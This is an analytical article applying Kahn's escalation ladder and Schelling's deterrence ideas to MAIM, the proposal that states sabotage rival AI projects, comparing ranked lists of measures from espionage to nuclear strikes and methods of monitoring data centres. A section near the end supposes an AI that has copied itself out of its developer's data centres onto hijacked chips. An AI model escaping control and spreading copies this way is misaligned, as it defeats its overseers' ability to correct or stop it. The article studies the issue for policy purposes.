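# Escalation ladders applied to coercive measures against rival AI projects

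## Kahn's escalation ladder and the ideas behind it

An escalation ladder is a list of hostile measures, ordered from mild to extreme, that strategists use to think about how a conflict grows or stops. Each measure, or group of similar measures, is a rung. The American strategist Herman Kahn published the best-known version in 1965, with a US-Soviet crisis in mind. Since 2025, writers on AI policy have applied the idea to a state that fears a rival's AI project and might spy on it, cut off its computer chips, sabotage it in secret or attack it openly. The most prominent proposal is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a condition in which any state that bids for AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. MAIM's vocabulary comes from Cold War arguments about threats and limits that largely fell out of use after 1991.

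### Kahn's forty-four rungs

Kahn was a physicist who joined the RAND Corporation, a think tank with close ties to the US Air Force, in 1947. He became notorious in 1960 for a book arguing that the United States could fight a nuclear war and win it. According to an essay in the British magazine Prospect, Kahn still wrote at that time that escalation would probably run out of control. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 suggested that two governments could manage a nuclear confrontation step by step. Kahn's *On Escalation*, published three years later, lays out 44 rungs between a quarrel and total nuclear war. The rungs fall into seven groups separated by six thresholds, which Kahn defined as lines whose crossing changes the character of the conflict.

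| Group | Rungs | Threshold at its lower edge |
|---|---|---|
| Subcrisis manoeuvring | 1–3 | (none) |
| Traditional crises | 4–9 | Don't rock the boat |
| Intense crises | 10–20 | Nuclear war is unthinkable |
| Bizarre crises | 21–25 | No nuclear use |
| Exemplary central attacks | 26–31 | Central sanctuary |
| Military central wars | 32–38 | Central war |
| Civilian central wars | 39–44 | City targeting |

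"Central" refers to the superpowers themselves. The central sanctuary is their home territory, which each might avoid attacking even while using nuclear weapons elsewhere. A central war is one they fight directly against each other.

Kahn's own descriptions, transcribed in Baloogan Campaign Wiki's *Kahn's Escalation Ladder*, are more concrete than the labels. At rung 1, the "ostensible crisis", governments use the language of crisis without quite meaning it. Rung 8 covers harassing acts of violence, which are more or less illegal and meant to confuse, exhaust or weaken an opponent. States often carry them out through clandestine or unattributed channels. By rung 12 the two sides are fighting a large conventional war, but both hold back their most efficient weapons. Rung 26, the first attack on home territory, is a deliberately harmless strike, perhaps on an empty desert or an isolated mountain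 top. At rung 44, "spasm war", a nation fires everything it has and aims for the greatest possible destruction, according to a 1965 review in The Harvard Crimson.

Some of Kahn's placements seem odd at first. In "barely nuclear war", rung 15, a nuclear weapon goes off by accident, or one side uses one and pretends it was an accident. Kahn put this rung below the line marked "no nuclear use" because he presumed that both sides would accept the event as a mishap or a limited episode. Whether an explosion crosses that threshold therefore depends on how the two governments interpret it. Economic pressure can also rank high on the ladder. Kahn put a "peaceful" worldwide embargo or blockade at rung 20, above a limited attack on the enemy's forces, because it continues after a single strike would be over.

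Kahn's choice of rungs also reflects his worries. Lawrence Freedman, a historian of nuclear strategy, told Prospect that the ladder offers almost thirty distinct ways of using nuclear weapons after rung 15. Morgan and colleagues (2008) point out in *Dangerous Thresholds*, a RAND study of how conflicts grow, that the ladder has few rungs of purely conventional force, and none on which a state uses chemical or biological weapons but no nuclear ones.

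### Skipped rungs and falls

Kahn called the ladder "a methodological device" in a passage that appears in a Hudson Institute collection of quotations from his books (Kahn co-founded the institute). He wrote that many paths lead from a low-level crisis to all-out war, none of them inevitable. Georgetown Security Studies Review (2022) likewise interprets the ladder as an aid to understanding a crisis, and says that no real crisis has to follow it. Kahn also drew up a hypothetical Soviet ladder, which differed from the American one.

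A conflict can skip rungs. Kahn called a sudden jump into large-scale violence an "eruption". He also compared escalation to a lift in a seven-floor department store, where each floor offers options of varying intensity. This is perhaps the better image, since it emphasizes the move between floors. Daniel Post of the US Naval War College told Prospect, for example, that in the war in Ukraine more Russian air sorties would not really be escalation, but a strike on NATO supply dumps outside Ukraine would be.

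States can move down the ladder as well as up, but Kahn thought descent was harder to arrange because one aggressive party can start a quarrel, while an agreement usually takes two. He also did not think de-escalation was always friendly. After the fall of France in 1940, for example, Hitler avoided provoking the British in the hope that they would lose the will to carry on.

Morgan and colleagues accept the ladder as a first sketch but say it misleads in two ways. First, the order of the rungs is often unclear. For example, they doubt that both sides and the onlookers would agree on whether the first conventional bombing of a city is worse than the first gas attack on soldiers. Second, they object that "you cannot fall up a ladder". Climbing takes effort, whereas wars often escalate when nobody intends it, and escalating is usually easier than de-escalating. They prefer the image of climbers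 crossing a steep mountainside, with the most extreme violence at the bottom. Some steps down the slope may help a climber along, but it is hard to stay in control of the descent.

### Three ways to escalate, and who gains from it

Kahn (1970), in *The Concept of Escalation*, explains that there is an incentive to escalate because either side in a typical limited conflict could win by trying harder, as long as the other side did not do the same. The extra effort might be small compared with the value of winning. Each side holds back mainly because it fears that the other will react, or overreact. The conflict therefore becomes a "competition in risk-taking", in which the side more willing to risk a larger war has an advantage.

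On Kahn's account, a state can raise its effort in three ways. It can fight more intensely, for instance with new weapons or against new kinds of target, widen the area of the conflict, or compound the conflict. Kahn's readers disagree about what compounding means. Morgan and colleagues take it to mean increasing the intensity and widening the area at the same time. *When the Fighting Has to Stop* (1967), a review article of the period, takes it to mean carrying the conflict into a more distant theatre, and calls the label infelicitous. Kahn's description of rung 13, in which a state retaliates in a completely different theatre while the main crisis is already intense, supports the second reading. The attraction of doing so is that each act can stay fairly low on the ladder while the crisis as a whole climbs.

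Kahn also named the advantage that an escalating side hopes for. Escalation dominance is a capacity that, other things being equal, lets one side enjoy "marked advantages in a given region of the escalation ladder". The advantage is tied to a region because a state may be much stronger on one part of the ladder and weaker on the next. NATO's planners worried about this unevenness in Europe. If the Soviet Union could win at one level of fighting, NATO would have to choose between losing the war and raising the violence to a level that might do it far more harm. In his last book, published posthumously in 1984, Kahn set a stricter condition, that Soviet leaders would always have to find conciliation preferable to further conflict.

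Morgan and colleagues note that escalation dominance helps a state coerce an enemy only to the extent that the enemy realises it is outmatched, and they doubt that states often attain it against a determined adversary. Freedman adds that dominance leaves the weaker side to decide whether to risk escalating further, and the danger is that it will.

### Conspicuous limits and shared risk

Many wars stay limited, which is puzzling if either side could win by trying harder. Thomas Schelling, an economist who had worked with Kahn at RAND, argued that enemies who want to hurt each other still share an interest in stopping somewhere. *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries*, a post on the blog Isegoria, reprints some of his writing about white flags, ambulances, prisoners and emissaries, all of which armies have usually respected while trying to destroy each other.

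Enemies at war can seldom negotiate such limits. Schelling argued that they instead settle on limits that are conspicuous to both, such as a river, a national border, or the difference between using a weapon and not using it at all. One of his examples was poison gas. Two armies can arrive at a rule of "no gas" without communicating, but to arrive at "some gas" they would have to discuss how much, where and against whom.

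Alain Enthoven, a Pentagon official of the time, called the line between conventional and nuclear weapons a firebreak, "a recognizable, qualitative distinction that both combatants can recognize and agree upon". On an escalation ladder, a firebreak is a gap between rungs that both sides recognise and hesitate to cross. Kahn agreed that no other line in war was "so clear, so sanctified by convention, so ratified by emotion", but he thought it was fragile. He believed that two or three uses of nuclear weapons would weaken the line so much that it would no longer be a strong barrier to further use in an intense dispute. Because such customs are hard to restore, he advised both sides to preserve whatever thresholds they had.

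Morgan and colleagues conclude that thresholds exist in the minds of the people fighting, so the force of a firebreak does not depend on the amount of damage on either side of it. They recall that the firebombing of Tokyo in March 1945 killed more people than the atomic bomb on Hiroshima did that August, yet both American and Japanese leaders saw Hiroshima as the start of a new phase. A line can therefore matter greatly to one side and go unnoticed by the other. In 1995 NATO planners used cruise missiles against an air-defence target in Bosnia purely because the missiles suited the job, but Serbian leaders saw the choice as a major escalation.

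Schelling's other idea is about what makes threats believable. A government's threat to start a nuclear war over a limited dispute is hard to believe, since carrying it out would be suicidal. The government can more plausibly threaten to do something that might lead to such a war through panic, a false alarm or a failure of communications. Schelling calls this the "threat that leaves something to chance" in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960). Instead of a ladder or a cliff edge, he pictured a curved slope that gets steeper towards a chasm, with the two adversaries roped together on it. Neither knows exactly where the footing gives way. If one takes a few steps down, the other may back off for fear that both will fall.

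These two ideas conflict. Conspicuous limits make a crisis safer by showing each side where the other means to stop, but the threat that leaves something to chance works because someone might fail to stop there. A state that removes the risk from every step therefore has little ability to threaten its rival.

### Deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation

Morgan and colleagues define escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one participant considers significant. They distinguish three mechanisms of escalation, each of which calls for a different remedy.

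The ladder depicts deliberate escalation, in which a state knowingly crosses a threshold, usually because it expects to gain or to avoid defeat. Germany did this with unrestricted submarine warfare in the First World War, but the campaign backfired by bringing the United States into the war. Inadvertent escalation happens when a state acts on purpose but does not realise that the other side will see a threshold crossed. In 1950, United Nations forces pushed north through Korea after Washington had considered and dismissed the chance that China would intervene. China sent in its army, and the war went on for more than two years. Historians long believed that the advance towards the Yalu river, on the Chinese border, was the trigger. Later work in Chinese records suggests that the threshold was the 38th parallel, much further south, which would mean that historians also misjudged it, despite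 decades of study. Accidental escalation comes from mistakes and poor discipline, as when a pilot bombs the wrong building or strays over a border.

A government can try to deter an opponent from escalating deliberately. Deterrence does not work against inadvertent escalation, because the opponent does not realize it is choosing to escalate. It has to learn where the line is before a threat can deter it. Preventing accidental escalation requires training, clear orders and firm command.

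Deterrence takes two forms. Deterrence by punishment threatens harm that outweighs the gains of an act even if the act succeeds. Deterrence by denial makes the act likely to fail, and so not worth attempting. (Input denial, which means withholding chips or other necessities from a rival, is a separate idea.) Morgan and colleagues regard punishment alone as the weaker of the two in a limited conflict. An enemy with a great deal at stake will endure a great deal of pain, and may doubt that an opponent with less at stake will accept the consequences of inflicting it. They add that threats need a matching assurance, so that the enemy believes it will be left in peace if it respects the line.

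That assurance can be hard to give. Schelling asked how the United States could prove that it was not launching a surprise attack if Soviet leaders suspected that it was. A denial would not be enough. He distinguished inspection that catches the guilty from inspection that lets the innocent prove their innocence, and he thought a crisis needs the second kind, with procedures both sides have worked out beforehand. Without those procedures, each side can mistake the other's precautions for preparations to attack, and each side's fear increases the other's.

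### A blockade instead of an air strike

The Cuban missile crisis illustrates most of these ideas. On 16 October 1962, President Kennedy learned that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. His advisers soon narrowed the serious options to a naval blockade of the island and an air strike on the missile sites, probably followed by an invasion. An air strike could have removed the missiles, but the air force could not guarantee that it would destroy them all. It would also have killed Soviet soldiers and put the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, under heavy pressure to retaliate, perhaps in Berlin.

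Kennedy chose the blockade and announced it on 22 October. He called it a "quarantine" because a blockade is traditionally an act of war. It did nothing about the missiles already on the island. Its advantages were that it left the next move to Khrushchev, whose ships could turn round or force their way through, and kept the air strike in reserve. A line of warships was also a very conspicuous limit. Kennedy added a threat of punishment by declaring that any missile fired from Cuba would bring full retaliation against the Soviet Union. The ships carrying weapons turned back. On 28 October Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles in return for a public American promise not to invade Cuba and a private one to remove American missiles from Turkey.

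The steps described so far were well judged, and they partly explain Kahn's confidence that crises can be managed. The events of 27 October fit Schelling's slope better. An American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace after a navigation error. American ships dropped small explosive charges to make a Soviet submarine surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. Soviet officers in Cuba shot down another spy plane without Moscow's permission, killing its pilot. Neither leader had chosen any of this. It is hard to say how much of the settlement came from the blockade and how much from the alarm that such incidents caused on both sides.

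### Why an AI project makes a target

Nuclear strategists knew that missiles, bombers and cities were worth attacking, and they understood what each one did. Gavin (2026), in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, returns to Schelling to ask what the Cold War can teach about newer technologies, whose effect on military competition is still uncertain. AI is a hard case because its most valuable parts are so different from one another.

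Developers train an advanced AI model by running software that adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. Training takes tens of thousands of specialised chips or more, running together for weeks or months. The chips sit in data centres that can draw as much electricity as a city and are too large to hide easily or move quickly. The most advanced chips are scarce, and only a handful of companies can make them or the machines that produce them, so governments can cut off supply at those companies. A training run lasts long enough for a rival to notice it and interfere, but developers save their progress as they go, so they may lose only days of work if interrupted.

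A finished model's weights are a computer file small enough to fit on a few hard drives. A thief who copies the file gets the result of the training without paying for it, and the owner still has the original. Because the file is easy to copy, the model may survive elsewhere if an attacker destroys a data centre. Running the model on a large scale still takes many chips, so data centres stay important after training ends.

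None of this would justify risking war if AI were an ordinary industry. The argument is driven by fear of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. One route to it could be intelligence recursion, fully autonomous AI research in which many AIs design their successors, perhaps faster than outsiders could follow. A government may fear that a rival will control such a system and use it to dominate everyone else. It may also fear that the rival will lose control of it, which would endanger the rival's own citizens too. A promise of peaceful intentions might ease the fear of domination, but it would not reassure a government that doubts the rival's competence.

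Schelling's problem of proving one's innocence also arises with AI projects, where it is harder to solve. Radar could show which way a bomber was flying, but in satellite images a data centre training a dangerous system looks much like one answering customers' questions.

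## The ladders proposed for AI projects

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, published *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. The paper argues that a state that fears a rival's AI project will disable it before it succeeds. If every major power can do this to the others, none can safely race ahead, a standoff the paper calls mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). The name imitates mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. The paper argues that MAIM already describes relations between the leading AI powers, because AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage.

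### The argument, premise by premise

Oscar Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI is artificial superintelligence) restates the argument as three premises, each of which assumes the earlier ones hold. Delaney treats the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur, though the reasoning applies to any pair of rivals. Russia may have more reason to attack than China, since it cannot compete in AI by other means.

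Delaney's argument assumes that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence, meaning that the Communist Party would fall or that China would no longer be a great power. The size of the gap between the two countries' AI matters, since reaching a milestone a week early would decide nothing. That gap could widen fast once AI systems do most AI research. China would be no safer if the United States lost control of its system. However, even an early superintelligence would have trouble disabling every Chinese nuclear weapon, and dozens might survive for retaliation.

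In *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington raises a more mundane doubt. A state with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans on a wide variety of tasks, would still have to turn it into wealth and weapons, and Stokes thinks this might not always work. He is writing about something weaker than superintelligence, though, so his doubt counts less against MAIM than it seems to.

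The premise concerns what Chinese leaders expect, which may differ from what would happen. Delaney thinks that influential people in China are more sceptical than their American counterparts that today's language models will develop into superintelligence. Stokes finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority in Beijing but is not yet the guiding aim it is in Silicon Valley. Leaders who do not fear a rival's superintelligence have no reason to sabotage its AI projects. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects more generally that MAIM can restrain only governments that already believe in it, and that there may always be someone who has not heard of it.

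The next premise is that China will act on its fear, with attacks that set American AI back by at least six months. The best reason to think so is that the United States could not make a binding promise never to use superintelligence to topple the Chinese government. Once it had the advantage, nobody could hold it to its word. Delaney considers whether Washington could train its AI models to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, but doubts that it would accept such a strict limit. But China also has good reason to fear retaliation, and it may hope to keep up by stealing American models, which would make sabotage unnecessary. Theft might not be enough, though, because China has fewer chips to run the stolen models on.

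Finally, the United States has to back down when attacked. Delaney expects most Americans to care more about avoiding a nuclear war than achieving supremacy, and a Chinese offer to slow down too would make a settlement easier for them to accept. But hawks in Washington might call a settlement a surrender. The government might also think China is bluffing, since Beijing's earlier "final warnings" had few consequences, or it might move AI development into hardened underground data centres and continue.

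The premises about China's attack and America's response depend on each other. China is less likely to attack if it expects America to retaliate forcefully. And if America is sure that China would attack and that America would then back down, it has little reason to race openly. MAIM would then work without any sabotage. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that the threat alone might lead countries to police themselves. Outsiders would find this very hard to confirm, because a country that MAIM had restrained would look much like one that had never wanted to race.

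Delaney also separates a prediction from a recommendation that readers of *Superintelligence Strategy* have often conflated with it. The prediction is that threats of sabotage will stop the United States from developing superintelligence alone, and the recommendation is a slow joint advance under such threats, as the safest course available. A reader commenting on *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, an Alignment Forum post about the strategy, complains that the authors present things they want to happen as bound to happen. The complaint seems fair, but it has less force against a theory of deterrence, because if leaders have to believe in MAIM for it to work, persuading them that it exists helps bring it about.

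The recommendation needs more support than the prediction, because a standoff can exist and still be a bad idea. Delaney compares three outcomes: MAIM leads to a nuclear war, MAIM leads to a negotiated slowdown, or China does nothing and the United States races ahead alone. Which risk is worth taking depends on how bad the war would be, how likely researchers are to make superintelligence safe without extra time, and how one values a future shared with China. *Against racing to AGI* adds that the standoff would probably be temporary, since chips and algorithms will keep improving during it.

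### From espionage to broader hostilities

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang arrange the possible attacks in a rising order:

1. **Espionage.** Intelligence agencies learn what a rival's project is doing and what it depends on.
2. **Covert sabotage.** Insiders or hackers secretly interfere with the model, its training or the supply of chips.
3. **Open cyberattacks.** The attacker visibly disrupts data centres or the power plants that feed them.
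4. **Kinetic attacks.** The attacker physically strikes the data centres.
5. **Broader hostilities.** The states threaten or attack things that have nothing to do with AI, or move on to the ladders of ordinary war.

Each step up this ladder changes the conflict in a different way. A state that moves from espionage to covert sabotage begins to interfere with the rival project. It gives up secrecy when it moves to open cyberattacks, and it uses explosives on the next rung. On the top rung the dispute extends beyond AI, and a crisis that reached this point could move to any rung of Kahn's ladder.

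The authors describe kinetic attacks as "likely unnecessary" but include them because some leaders might think a strike less dangerous than letting one actor risk dominating or destroying the world. The reader who complained about inevitability welcomed this as a frank statement of something other writers had left unsaid.

Strikes are unnecessary only if the milder measures work. Delaney notes that people who favour MAIM should therefore not want AI companies to reach the highest standard of cybersecurity. If spies can see into a project and hackers can disrupt it, a frightened rival has options short of missiles, but a perfectly defended data centre would leave that rival to choose between doing nothing and bombing it. However, weak security also lets in criminals and allows a rival to steal the model.

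Export controls do not appear among the five rungs. Hendrycks and his co-authors discuss keeping chips out of the wrong hands under a separate heading, nonproliferation, whose main purpose is to deny dangerous AI to terrorists and other rogue actors. Delaney also sets export controls apart, in a note that groups them with sanctions and proxy wars as pressure not directly related to AI. That description fits a general trade embargo better than a ban on selling AI chips. A state that withholds chips to slow a rival's project wants the same result as a saboteur but acts openly. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, so a ladder without export controls omits the measure that Washington has used most visibly. Kahn's ladder, by contrast, includes a worldwide embargo on one of its high rungs.

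### Longer lists and different orders

Delaney's own list is longer and more violent. In ascending order of severity it runs:

1. cyberattacks on training runs and data centres;
2. unattributed sabotage of data centres, up to and including blowing them up;
3. frequent assassinations of leading AI researchers;
4. conventional missile strikes on data centres and the electricity grid;
5. tactical nuclear strikes on AI infrastructure;
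6. nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, whose electromagnetic pulse would wreck electronics across the continental United States.

He thinks China is much less likely to use the later measures than the earlier ones. The nuclear rungs are attacks on an AI project only in a very loose sense. An electromagnetic pulse over a whole continent would disable the data centres along with nearly everything else that runs on electricity, and the victim would almost certainly treat it as general war. *Superintelligence Strategy* would presumably class it as broader hostilities.

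The two lists also order the milder rungs differently. Hendrycks and his co-authors put covert sabotage below open cyberattacks because they treat the loss of secrecy as an escalation. Delaney puts all cyberattacks below unattributed sabotage, apparently because he cares more about physical harm. A secretly arranged explosion at a data centre would therefore rank near the bottom of Hendrycks's ladder, below any open cyberattack, but above every cyberattack on Delaney's. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* gives a third order, from cyberattacks through the poisoning of models to the destruction of data centres or chip supply chains, and does not take secrecy into account.

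Stokes's August 2026 report sorts the choices facing governments by how far AGI has advanced and does not propose a ladder. In its four phases, the United States and China are both pursuing AGI, one is close to achieving it, only one has it, or both have it. He warns that these phases may blur if AGI arrives gradually or nobody can observe its arrival. His recommendations include diplomatic channels with allies and with China, better tracking of what goes into AGI, and a rehearsal in which American officials would work out when and how to intervene against a Chinese AGI project. The options he wants Washington to examine range from diplomacy through espionage and cyber operations to military strikes. The strikes got most of the attention, in headlines such as The Star's *US urged to consider military strikes to stop China achieving AGI first* (2026).

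One of Stokes's recommendations fits badly on any ladder of violence. He wants the United States to be ready to reverse engineer or steal AGI if China gets it first. Theft is a quiet measure, but it comes late in his phases because its purpose is to catch up after prevention has failed. A government following those phases could therefore consider bombing a data centre before it considers stealing from it.

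### What makes one rung higher than another

The proposals differ because a measure can count as "higher" if more people notice it, or if it destroys more, kills more people, cannot be undone, or delays the rival for longer. Rough scores for six measures show how much the rankings differ between these meanings. The scores are judgements rather than measurements, and they assume the target is a large data centre that shares its electricity supply with a city.

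| Measure | Visibility | Physical damage | Deaths | Time to undo | Delay to the project |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spying | Very low | None | None | Months | None |
| Chip embargo | Total | None | None | Days | 6–24 months |
| Theft of a model | Low | None | None | Never | None |
| Secret spoiling of a training run | Low | None | None | Weeks | 1–6 months |
| Open cyberattack on a power supply | High | Some | None to hundreds | Days to weeks | 0–2 months |
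| Missile strike on a data centre | Total | Heavy | A few to dozens | A year or more | 3–12 months |

Visibility here means how likely the target is to find out what happened and who did it. The time to undo a measure excludes deaths, which have their own column. Spying takes months to undo because the victim cannot take the secrets back and has to wait for them to become outdated. The theft of a model cannot be undone, since the thief can make any number of copies. A government can lift an embargo with a signature, but the chip industry that the rival has built in the meantime will remain.

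The delays are the least certain entries. Delaney gives little guidance. He sets six months as the shortest delay that would count for his second premise and mentions a setback of years only for the electromagnetic pulse. A spoiled training run delays the developer only slightly if engineers notice early and return to a saved copy, but much more if they discover the fault only when the model is finished. An embargo causes almost no delay at first, because the rival still has the chips it bought earlier, but the delay grows as those chips age. The missile strike scores lower than the embargo on the assumption that the developer has other data centres to fall back on.

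A cyberattack on a power supply has the widest range of possible death tolls. A long blackout in cold weather can be deadly. The winter storm that cut off electricity across much of Texas in February 2021 killed more than two hundred people. Hackers have not yet caused a comparable disaster. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* points out that cyberattacks have never disabled a whole society, even in the war in Ukraine, where Russia had every reason to use its full capabilities. A low death toll is therefore more likely, but a government ordering the attack could not rely on it.

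The measures rank differently in each column. The chip embargo ties for most visible and causes the longest delay, yet it breaks nothing, kills nobody and is the easiest to undo. Theft is hard for the victim to reverse, though it otherwise looks nearly harmless. The missile strike does the most physical damage, but a blackout could kill more people than a strike on a building with a small staff.

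Suppose one measure ranks above another only if it scores at least as high in every column and higher in at least one. Then only three of the fifteen possible pairs of the six measures can be ranked. Theft ranks above spying, and the missile strike ranks above both spying and secret sabotage of a training run. For the other twelve pairs, the ranking depends on which column one cares about. The measures therefore form only a partial order, whereas a ladder needs a total order, in which every pair can be ranked.

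Different scores would change how many pairs have a settled order, but the measures still wouldn't form a ladder. If spying is judged to leave nothing to undo, it drops to the bottom in every column and six pairs have a settled order. If the data centre is also remote and has its own power plant, an attack on the power supply no longer threatens a city, so the missile strike ranks above the cyberattack too and the count rises to seven. Delaney recommends remote sites to anyone who favours MAIM for much the same reason. The other eight pairs still have no settled order.

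Adding columns would only make agreement harder, but the existing five don't account for Delaney's ranking of assassination above blowing up data centres. Assassination destroys no equipment and might kill fewer people than a large explosion. His ranking makes sense if deliberately hunting down civilian scientists breaks a rule that most governments want to keep, and none of the columns measures that.

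A planner might rank measures by how strongly the target would retaliate. Stokes reasons partly in this way. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes him as suggesting that cyberattacks to sabotage AGI "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". Leaders probably care most about expected retaliation. But planners want a ladder partly to predict how the other side will react, and they can't get that prediction from a ladder built on their own guesses about the reaction. The ranking would also have to change with the target, since a country that makes its own chips will mind an embargo less than one that imports them all.

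The practical danger is that two governments will judge the same act by different criteria without realising it. A state that steals a model may regard the theft as ordinary spying because it broke nothing and hurt nobody, while the victim may see the permanent loss of its most valuable possession. Similarly, officials who impose a chip embargo may think of it as trade policy, while the other side counts the months it has lost. These misunderstandings create the conditions for inadvertent escalation. A government that calls its next step "lower" therefore has to say by what criterion, and it has some reason to ask whether its rival uses the same one.

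### When the target is a private company

All of these proposals assume that one government is coercing another. Delaney admits that this describes China better than the United States, where private companies make many of the key decisions about AI. He keeps the assumption because he expects the US government to take a more active role once Chinese attacks begin. That may be right for the later stages of a crisis, but the lower rungs of a ladder are supposed to work before a crisis gets that far.

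A government may not know that it has something to answer for. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, asked a US Senate subcommittee what the US government would do if a leading company announced a model that could, at the touch of a button, do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1% of human ones. A rival government would read the same announcement. If it decided that the US had crossed a red line, it would be threatening officials in Washington who had not chosen to cross it and might have no legal power to make the company stop.

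Delaney argues that gradual escalation can show where a state's red lines are, even if nobody has agreed on them beforehand. Small attacks come first, leaving time to negotiate before worse ones. This works only if the people being threatened can do what the attacker wants. A company's managers can delay a product or shut down a training run, but they cannot sign a treaty or promise that a competitor across town will stop as well. They may well treat an open cyberattack as a crime, restore their systems and return to work. The attacker could threaten the government instead, but it would then have to wait for the government to gain control of the company, and it may not do so if it thinks it has only weeks.

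Companies are easier to coerce than states in some ways. A firm needs suppliers, customers and investors that it can seldom replace by decree, so an embargo may hurt it sooner than it would hurt a state willing to spend whatever the project costs. But a firm might also move its project by renting computing power in a third country, where an attack would involve an uninvolved government and affect every other customer using the same building.

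The target's private status matters less as the measures become more violent. Governments commonly leave companies to deal with spies and hackers largely by themselves, but no government could treat a missile strike that killed its citizens on its own territory as a matter between the attacker and a business. An attacker that at first saw the project as a company's affair would be at war with a country within a few rungs.

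### When the AI has escaped

Fear of losing control of AI is one of the motives for MAIM, but the ladder is a poor guide to what governments should do if control is lost. Suppose an AI has copied itself out of its developer's data centres and is running on rented or hijacked chips in several countries. Threatening the developer would achieve nothing, because it already wants to stop the AI and cannot. The AI may be able to understand a threat, and might even offer a bargain, but no government could reliably check that it had kept its side, or that the copy that agreed could commit the other copies to the deal.

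Measures meant to send a message, such as a harmless demonstration strike or a small cyberattack that warns of larger ones, are useless in this situation because there is nobody to persuade. A measure has to disable the AI or help someone else disable it. Spying is still useful because somebody has to find the copies. A chip embargo is much too slow, since the AI is running on chips that already exist. Sabotaging the training run comes too late, unless the AI has begun to train a successor. Cutting off the power or destroying the machines could work at a particular site, but an attacker who misses one copy may gain very little, because that copy can make more.

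Delaney points out that an uncontrolled superintelligence could disempower both the United States and China, which gives the two governments a reason to help each other. The developer might give its rivals a copy of the model to study, after years of trying to keep it from them. If the AI is running in a Chinese data centre, Beijing can cut the power at Washington's request, without any attack. The third rung of the MAIM ladder includes cutting a data centre's power as a hostile act, but a shutdown with the host's consent is not on the ladder.

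That kind of help depends on governments believing that the escape is real. If a cyberattack cripples a Chinese power company and investigators trace it to servers in the United States, the Chinese government will have to decide whether an escaped AI or the American government was responsible, knowing that American officials would blame the AI in either case.

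## Monitoring a rival project and deciding when to act

Every rung above espionage depends on the intelligence that espionage gathers. Before a government can sensibly sabotage a rival's AI project, it has to know how big the project is and whether it is working toward superintelligence or a commercial product, such as a better customer-service tool. Outsiders can judge a project's size fairly well but have much more trouble judging its purpose and progress.

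### What outsiders can see

Large AI data centres show up clearly in satellite images. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the research group measures them from commercial images, permits and company statements. Analysts can tell a modern AI data centre from a warehouse by the combination of cooling units around the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. They count the fans on the cooling units to estimate how much heat the building gives off, and from that roughly how much electricity it uses and how many chips it holds. Their power estimate is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time.

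The method also works in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, an entry updated in November 2026, lists a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia as having 170 megawatts of computing equipment, with as much computing power as about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. An intelligence agency can presumably produce better estimates than a private research group.

Smaller sites are harder to find. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the lower limit for satellite detection at about 10 MW, based on a single test in which an image classifier found every data centre above that size and missed all four below it.

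| H100-equivalents | Power | What a satellite could notice |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on such a small building |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Nothing distinctive, since everything fits in a 12-metre container |

These figures assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If a state is trying to, Koopmanschap and Barten would not rule out a secret facility of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. Such a facility would need its own electricity supply to stay out of the grid operator's records, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW, which the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce.

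Sales records can reveal chips that satellites miss. In a worldwide count of 20.2 million advanced AI chips, researchers traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. The other 4.5 million include 1.12 million attributed to China and many whose owners are small or unknown. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could reduce the untraced total to about a million. That would still be enough for many secret data centres, and investigators may not know where a chip is even if they know who owns it.

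Electricity records can reveal much smaller sites. A developer might split a training run among hundreds of small groups of chips, called islands, which work separately and exchange results periodically. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculates that an island of 16 H100s would use about 26 kilowatts including cooling, as much as twenty American homes. It would also run day and night, unlike most businesses. If it had its own meter, an electricity company could usually identify it. In the 2010s, Canadian utility staff located illegal cannabis farms of about the same size by comparing the power entering each part of British Columbia's grid with the power customers paid for.

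But this method needs data from inside the electricity companies of the country being monitored. The American and Chinese governments could each use it to police their own firms, but neither could use it on the other's firms without getting permission or stealing the data.

### What stays inside the building

Buildings and chips show how fast a project could go, but they reveal little about its ideas. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, Jason Ross Arnold (2025) argues that MAIM relies too heavily on computing power, chips and data centres, when new algorithms, model designs and more efficient ways of learning from data may matter as much. His example is R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. It cost considerably less to build than comparable American models, and senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it surprised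 them.

An intelligence recursion would be harder still to recognise, since satellite images cannot show what a data centre is working on. Parshall's work suggests that the pattern of a site's electricity use can show whether it is training a model or running one. That would not reveal whether people or AIs had planned the training. And AIs that do research spend much of their time running, as they would when answering customers' questions. The best evidence of a recursion would be in the developer's internal messages, code and work schedules. Outsiders often don't know who is using a data centre, because AI companies rent computing power under secret contracts.

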